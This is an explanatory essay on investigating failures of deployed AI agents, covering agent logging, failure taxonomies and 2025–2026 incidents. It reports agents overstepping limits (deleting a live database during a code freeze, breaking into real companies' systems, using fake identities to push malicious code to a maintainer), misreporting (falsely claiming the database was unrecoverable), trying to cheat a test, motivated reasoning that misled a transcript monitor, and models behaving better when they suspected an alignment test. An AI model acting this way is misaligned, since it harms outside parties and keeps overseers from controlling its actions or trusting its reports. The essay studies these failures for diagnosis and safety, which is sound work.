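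A high score can also be misleading because an example may resemble the behaviour in some irrelevant way. *Under the Influence* (2026) therefore trains one model with the suspect data and another without it, to confirm that the data caused the behaviour. Such checks can take a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, retraining to validate the attributions took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report retraining Opus 4.6 without the mismatched examples, so those examples are a likely but unproven cause of the Russian replies.

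## Records and errors in deployed agents

Most companies that run agents can't read the model's activations or retrain it. If the refund shop had bought its agent from a software company, the shop could investigate the €4,800 payment only with the records that the product stores and shows to customers.

### What agent products let customers see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They include 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documentation, websites and demos, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of them made substantive comments.

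Ten of the 30 agents show detailed traces of their actions together with the model's reasoning. Six show summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach a usage limit. With only a summary of the reasoning, the refund shop couldn't distinguish between the possible causes.

These counts describe what companies make public. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and for many of the business platforms they couldn't tell from the documentation whether customers can monitor individual runs. A developer may also keep complete logs that its customers never see.

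Even then, the record may be split between companies. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business builds an agent by filling in templates, HubSpot's software runs it, and an automatic process picks one of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use of such an agent and that the business can't inspect the model's behaviour. If a Breeze agent had made the refund error, the shop would know what it had typed into the template but might need HubSpot to tell it which model had processed the order.

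Outsiders who deal with an agent often can't tell that it is one. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

### How production teams check their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main results use the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. All the questions were optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

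Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. A person can read a ten-step transcript in full, so finding the faulty step should be much easier in many of these agents' runs than in the long benchmark runs, where the median is 32 steps.

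Confirming a repair looks harder. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Without such tasks, a team cannot test a reworded instruction by running the agent 300 times and checking its answers. Some teams also learn of errors late. One agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and its team discovers mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients.

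Pan and colleagues set out to study successful deployments and recruited mostly through events and their own professional networks, so their sample probably leaves out teams that gave up on an agent because they couldn't find its errors. The step counts may also be out of date, since newer models can work alone for longer.

Figures on logging come mainly from companies that sell monitoring software, and they are hard to reconcile. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 94% of respondents with agents in production had some form of monitoring, and 71.5% had full tracing of individual steps and tool calls. Elastic found that 85% of the organisations it surveyed planned to monitor their language-model applications, but only 8% had finished setting this up. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, and a team that has only started setting up monitoring may count itself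 as having "some". Full tracing also doesn't guarantee a usable record, because default settings may leave out the content of tool calls.

Having a trace also doesn't guarantee that people can work with it. *XAgen* (2025), a paper on a debugging tool, reports interviews with 12 practitioners at one multinational company. They complained that they couldn't interrupt a workflow once it had started, and they wanted to track what each agent had contributed.

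### Sorting 1,642 transcripts by type of failure

Companies rarely publish transcripts from live agents, so researchers who want many transcripts mostly use runs they produced or collected themselves. The best-known result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks for building teams of agents and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups.

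*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists most of the types of failure. Failures of system design include repeating steps and ignoring the task or an assigned role. Failures between agents include not asking for clarification, withholding information and ignoring what another agent said. Failures of verification include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

An LLM labelled the full set of transcripts. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), its labels matched those of human experts 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. The formula for this chance-corrected score is:

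kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both figures describe the same labels, chance agreement was about 74%. That is plausible, because most types of failure are absent from most transcripts, so an annotator who usually answers "absent" will usually be right. The 0.77 is therefore the better guide to how much to trust the labels.

Agreement tends to fall as the categories get narrower. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators using a different taxonomy had an agreement score of 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on detailed ones. The score is the number of labels that both annotators chose divided by the number that either chose.

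MAST was designed for teams of agents, but some of its failure types fit the refund run. At step 3 the agent failed to ask for clarification, and at step 5 it approved a wrong result. The shop can't work out what to change from these labels because, like AgentRx's category "misinterpretation of tool output", they are too broad. Developers may still find such lists useful as a reminder of what can go wrong. In a survey for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), 122 of 145 developers said that another taxonomy, with 34 detailed types of fault, broadly matched their experience.

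A list of failure types also depends on the systems it was drawn from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep separate contexts. Three MAST types, including loss of conversation history, don't arise in these teams because they require a shared process. The teams also fail in ways that MAST doesn't include.

Researchers draw different lessons about repair from such counts. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues, who concluded that better models won't be enough, since even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is flawed. In *Understanding Communication Failures*, better evidence reduced failures, while changing the team's structure mainly changed how the systems failed. The agents in that study discussed their answers with each other, so the finding may not hold for teams that divide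 up the work. Counting failures can't settle the matter, which requires experiments that change only the model or only the structure.

### What 6,390 transcripts revealed about a test

Reading transcripts can also show that the fault lies in the measurement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a 2025 review of its own tests in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Agents based on nine models had each attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The usual result of such a test is the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in ten attempts.

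The reviewers first read some failed attempts at ten of the puzzles. They then counted messages and tool calls by computer, searched for telltale phrases, and had an LLM label individual messages in a sample of the transcripts.

About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which the institute calls B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these were variants of a refusal to help. B4 typically submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve puzzles it had never tried, although anyone who saw only the score would have taken the refusals for a lack of skill.

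Three other models gave up on some tasks after an initial attempt, and declared them impossible, gave the user instructions or asked for help. Whenever a model replied without a tool call, the scaffold prompted it to continue, and these prompts filled up the context. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high". The institute didn't fix these problems and rerun the test, so it doesn't know how many more puzzles the models would have solved without them.

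Counting messages was enough to reveal B4's refusals. The LLM scans were more expensive, at about £300 for ten checks on 90 failed transcripts. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £21,000, though successful attempts were shorter and would cost less to scan.

The scans worked better on single messages than on whole transcripts. Scanning single messages suits refusals, which are recognisable on their own. It would work badly for the refund run, because a note that a customer is due €4,800 looks fine until someone compares it with the price of a lamp.

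The institute's US counterpart, CAISI, has used AI tools in the same way. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the tools helped the agency find and fix cases of models cheating in its own tests.

### Replit and the database that could be restored

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the deletion happened during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything. The user had delegated the whole coding task, and the agent issued several consequential commands without separate approval. It also wrongly said that the database could not be restored.

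If a user had believed the agent, they might have given up on data that still existed. The agent's statement about the backup can be checked only by looking at the backup or trying to restore it. Similarly, the refund agent's closing message that it had paid the refund in full can be checked only by looking at the payment itself.

To find out why the agent broke the freeze, an investigator would first need the agent's exact context at the moment of the deletion, to see whether the instructions were still there or the scaffold had dropped them. The agent's permissions evidently allowed the deletion, so they can't have been enforcing the freeze. Whatever the cause, withdrawing write access during a freeze would stop any such command.

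### Anthropic and the faults outside the model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. The bugs degraded responses only intermittently, and the decline at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On 12 September, about five weeks after the first complaints, Anthropic announced in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and put mitigations in place.

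This adds a fifth possible cause of the refund error. Suppose the documentation gave the unit, the scaffold passed it on, and a faulty server then garbled the model's output. The shop's record would contain the unit and the usual model name, so the shop would conclude that the model had failed to use the unit. A rerun might go to a healthy server and produce €48, making the original error look random. The shop could spend weeks rewriting its instructions without fixing the server fault.

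Anthropic was better able to compare servers, but privacy limits kept its engineers from freely reading the conversations that had gone wrong, which slowed the search. A customer who notices a strange answer can help by sending the provider the transcript.

### Hugging Face and the unknown intruder

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used LLM agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. These agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

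The company first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Hugging Face couldn't establish whose agent it was or which model it ran on. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that OpenAI had been running an internal test of the models' hacking abilities. Signed requests, like those ChatGPT Agent sends, might have identified the source sooner, but an agent breaking into a system can't be relied on to sign its requests.

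Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, fuller account by Hugging Face, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs in a sandbox, a separate environment where the agent had run code. The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so it would omit any that left no trace in those logs.

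The length of the incident also needed correcting. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, but only about two and a half of them were inside Hugging Face's systems. An investigator needs this distinction to know which logs to search and which safeguards were active at the time.

Hugging Face infers that the agent was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. The agent's actions fit that explanation, but its instructions, context and reasoning would be much better evidence, and OpenAI had those. OpenAI published far less than Hugging Face, a contrast Forlini (2026) pointed out in late July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

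### What a catalogue of incidents leaves out

Three cases can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. A larger collection can't show this either if some kinds of incident are more likely to be included than others. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability databases to court records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of incidents made public from 2022 to September 2026. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

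In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. But 75 of the 336 came from a single security research site, and none of those involved real harm. Excluding the ten largest sources raises the share to 40%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many runs went well. Companies also seldom report a safeguard that worked, so if a limit had stopped the €4,800 payment, the case would probably never have become public.

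The missing comparison group matters just as much for finding causes. In the same 336 records, real harm is far more common with fully autonomous agents than with assistants, which act only in response to a user. Most of that difference comes from how the cases became public:

| How the case became public | Assistants: real harm | Fully autonomous agents: real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in actual use | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
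| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Vulnerability reported to the developer | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Almost all the records about assistants are vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which rarely involve a victim. Among failures without an attacker, the assistants did slightly worse, but this is based on only four cases. These records can't show whether autonomy makes agents more dangerous, though it may well do so. Testing this would require comparing similar agents with more and less autonomy on similar work, including all the runs in which nothing happened.

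Public reports also tend to leave out information needed for a diagnosis. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't mention how any safeguard performed, and Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish the agent's tool access for any record.

They recommend using the catalogue to find gaps in tests instead. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as destructive commands that nobody had asked for. InjecAgent, a security benchmark for agents, has 1,054 test cases that all depend on an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still make ordinary errors such as misreading a price.

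## Two investigations of one model's misconduct in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated separate sets of incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and companies during tests of its hacking abilities. They had far better evidence than public incident reports usually contain. Both could read the full transcripts and rerun the model from chosen points, and Anthropic could also examine the model's activations and its training.

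### How Anthropic found its incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the access.

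In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access, because Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic's AI-run search for transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet overlooked some of them. The missing transcripts surfaced in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

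Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the four known cases again is a useful but weak check on the search, because a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

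| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
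| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated system after making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |

### The diagnosis that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), although it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. But its evidence about what the models believed came mainly from their reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation.

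Anthropic revised this diagnosis in September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had done so partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

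The two diagnoses require different fixes. If the models had only been misinformed, a sealed network and an accurate prompt would be enough. If they tend to explain away evidence that gets in the way of a task, they could do the same in other settings, so their training has to change too. Anthropic still thinks a properly sealed network would have prevented the incidents, so the misconfiguration contributed to them under either diagnosis.

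The revision also weakened Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might behave better. That suggestion was based on the research model, which was the newest of the three then under review and the only one to stop when it recognised a real company. Anthropic later restarted that run repeatedly from the moment of recognition, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays.

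The model might have stopped more often in longer replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that continues once tends to keep going, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### What Mythos 5 could recognise

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly read only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the remaining 27%.

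Part of this gap is reasonable, because the model in the incident had read that there was no internet access and the fresh copies hadn't. But contrary evidence should gradually outweigh such a statement. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and the model then sees three independent signs that are each ten times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds are then 1,000 to 99 in favour of the real internet, a probability of about 91%. Hacking tests often include realistic details, so actual signs would usually be weaker evidence than this, but Mythos 5 saw a great many of them.

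Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the malicious software around action 1,400. The model was still encountering signs of the real internet, so new evidence is unlikely to explain the fall. The figure jumped to about 40% after the scaffold condensed the context for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated text had influenced the answers, although the first condensation had no such effect.

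Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead.

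Such contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of a belief. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

### What changed its actions

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that it was not in one should have stopped it. To test this by resampling, Anthropic edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to publishing the software, then let the model continue for five turns while another Claude model simulated the tool results.

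When an edit gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence of the real internet, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of the replays, roughly as often as without the edit. Evidence that the environment was fake made no clear difference to its actions either.

This is the best evidence against the July diagnosis, although "might be real" can mean anything from slight doubt to near certainty. But when Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software instead.

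Anthropic also inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recent it was:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity overrides the instruction. The experiment may exaggerate this effect. If the turns after an early reminder were copied unchanged from the original transcript, the model was reading a history in which it had already ignored the reminder, and it may have continued the pattern. The results are a reason for people who run agents to have the scaffold repeat important limits at every step. Even then, the model continued in one replay out of ten, so important limits also need enforcement outside the model.

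The same kind of misconduct had a different cause in Opus 4.7. When questioned during the attack, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. Adding a registration record for a years-old business hardly changed how often it engaged with the company's site (69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in almost all of those cases the model only read. A forceful message from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

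The research model's target shut down partway through the test, and the model looked for another. In replays, Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end an impossible task without penalty, and each time it ended the task within four turns of finding the target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its incident, but a fault in the scaffold prevented it.

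A log of actions alone would show four intrusions into real systems. The replays point to different remedies for them.

### Weak evidence from inside the model

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's activations for doubts that the model didn't express in its text. Patterns for words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions where the model called the environment simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable descriptions. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the descriptions referred to it as real.

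The descriptions also suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification in those answers, so the descriptions may only restate the text. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

Anthropic trusts the model's reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The edited replays seem more informative for this incident, because it was in doubt whether the model's own account was honest. But their results are sensitive to how the researchers set them up.

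A model's reasoning can also mislead an automated reader. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems uses a language model to review transcripts after the fact. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed, because the reasoning had led the system to treat the environment as simulated. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, where the system would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. An investigator who uses a language model to read transcripts could therefore run it with and without the reasoning and examine where the results differ.

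### The search for a cause in training

To find out why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, Anthropic then went through transcripts from reinforcement learning and found that milder forms of biased reasoning were fairly common. For example, a model would recognise a rule, notice that the tests didn't enforce it, and break it. A classifier flagged this kind of behaviour in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. Since the rate didn't rise, Anthropic doubts that the training directly rewarded biased reasoning.

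One finding resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or application was simulated. The model was right that the websites were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved using websites or applications, and a flaw in some of those tasks made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic suggests that training mainly in simulations may make models tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

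Another possible cause was the lack of "alignment environments" in the released model's training. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had developed a few early ones, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it.

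Later, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a broader set of these tasks. It scored the models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best:

| Version of Mythos 5 | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 6 | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |
| Released version | 4 | 4.1 |

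Anthropic concluded that leaving out the original tasks was a mistake and "likely did contribute" to the model's misalignment. The comparison supports this, because both later versions started from the same point. But the broader set isn't the one Anthropic had left out, and the released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The scores also come from simulated scenarios, so they don't show that the extra training would have prevented the incident. Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause.

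### Whether later models show a correction without a diagnosis

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had a median score of 1 on the same scale. Anthropic also built a simulated hacking test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate test, Mythos 5 tried to break out of a restricted environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic wrote in its assessment that Mythos 5 was the worst model on that test, but the assessment's chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.

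Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the investigation, so it can't have designed the newer models' training around this diagnosis. It tentatively attributes the improvement to better training tasks and more alignment training. If that is right, general changes to training reduced a fault that nobody had fully explained, as with the drugs in London's argument from medicine.

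"Correction" still seems too strong a word, because a rate of about a third is still high, though Anthropic warns that the automated tester actively provoked bad behaviour and probably inflated all the figures. Several older models did no worse than the newer ones on the hacking test, with Opus 4.6 at 21% and Opus 4.7 at 22%. Mythos 5 was an exception on this measure, and the newer models returned to roughly the earlier level.

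The older models' results also raise a doubt about the diagnosis. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often, so biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 stood out. Recklessness may also have contributed, or Mythos 5 may have been capable enough to act on its reasoning where an older model would have got stuck.

Anthropic had a general reason to remove flawed training tasks, even though nobody had diagnosed this incident. It already had evidence that models which learn to exploit such tasks can go on to cross other boundaries. When it deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit these flaws, that version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models it tested did so. But without knowing the specific cause of this incident, Anthropic has no way to predict where the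 behaviour might return. Before the incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and misbehaved in nine of them, about one in five.

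In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

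The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, so a false claim about the network can't explain what they did. The institute lists several contributing factors, including a hard task, unrestricted access and the lack of monitoring during the runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause.

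Unlike Anthropic in July, the institute did not conclude what the agent had believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real". The model still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

### The institute's investigation in October

The institute published its diagnosis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October. The researchers had the full chain of thought for every model they analysed, including OpenAI's, and worked from unredacted transcripts. They didn't have detailed information about how the developers had trained the models.

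Access to the full reasoning let the researchers avoid one source of error. When they used summarised reasoning instead, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained refusals to continue. They think these refusals came from the model that wrote the summaries, not from the agent. A similar refusal appears in the original incident, so someone with only the summary might have concluded that Mythos 5 had objected to its own attack.

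Their main experiment started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code:

1. They had the scaffold condense the context into a summary.
2. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, such as "personas".
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results, and classified whether it carried on with the attack.
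5. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

After about four clarifications about the target, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section to the summary reading "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

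Most of the other models also sometimes attacked when they would have said, if asked, that attacking would harm someone. This result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

A model might attack simply because it doesn't think about harm until someone asks. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But this explanation is incomplete for Mythos 5, because when Anthropic asked it follow-up questions, it seldom changed course even after admitting a risk.

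Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. The most common, which appeared in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments the researchers saw supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Mythos 5 used more of them than the other models tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic.

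Ordinary mistakes would probably point in both directions, so the researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". But they built their list from arguments they had seen, and they had few chances to see bad arguments for "real" because the models mostly conclude "simulated". The pattern therefore suggests a bias but doesn't measure it precisely.

### Where the two investigations agree

Anthropic published its own analysis of the institute's incident the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

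Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the 83% fell to 13% when a warning about harm to real people was added to the model's notes before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. Explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%.

Timing probably explains the apparent conflict between the 13% and the institute's finding that 16 clarifications made no difference. The institute edited the summary after Mythos 5 had taken steps against the maintainer, whereas Anthropic's warning came before the attack. Both results fit the momentum effect that Anthropic had described in September.

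Both investigations conclude that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured whatever let it continue with its task, and that its answers became less accurate as it went on. In the institute's replays, the model increasingly described the maintainer as simulated. Opus 5 reviewed only the tool calls and results, and in 18 of 25 runs it judged that the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

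This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be. The two groups worked closely and exchanged findings, although the institute calls Anthropic's analysis independent. Both also relied heavily on Claude models to classify text and simulate tool results, so they may share some errors.

### Why newer models did better

The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios modelled on the incident and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

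| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Models can get the same score for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, the main grounds given in its reasoning were that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5, the main grounds were practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

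Anthropic's newer models did much better here too, but Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute this to better alignment. The newer models were far more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs. In the institute's replays, this suspicion generally led a model not to attack, so either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the scores.

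Anthropic favours the explanation from training. Its main reservation about its own tests is that a model may misbehave because it recognises that the internet is simulated, which would make the models look worse than they are. The institute has the opposite worry, that a model will behave well because it recognises an alignment test, which would make the models look better than they are. Both can happen in the same test, and the errors don't necessarily cancel out.

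Anthropic's experiment with extra alignment environments is inconclusive. Training on impossible tasks that reward giving up could teach a model to respect limits, but it could also teach the model to recognise that kind of task. Comparing the models only on runs in which none of them mentioned a possible test would help somewhat, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

The two investigations also differ on how training may have produced the fault. The institute suspects that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches conclusions that help complete tasks, whether or not those conclusions are true, though it describes its evidence as relatively indirect. Anthropic saw no rise in biased reasoning during reinforcement learning. This counts against a simple version of the idea but doesn't rule it out, because a tendency that holds steady at 2% during training could still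 appear in a much more severe form on a long and nearly impossible task.

METR has agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, and the institute is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. The agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets the company's staff share confidential information. METR could therefore ask about the training that the institute couldn't examine. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published either review.
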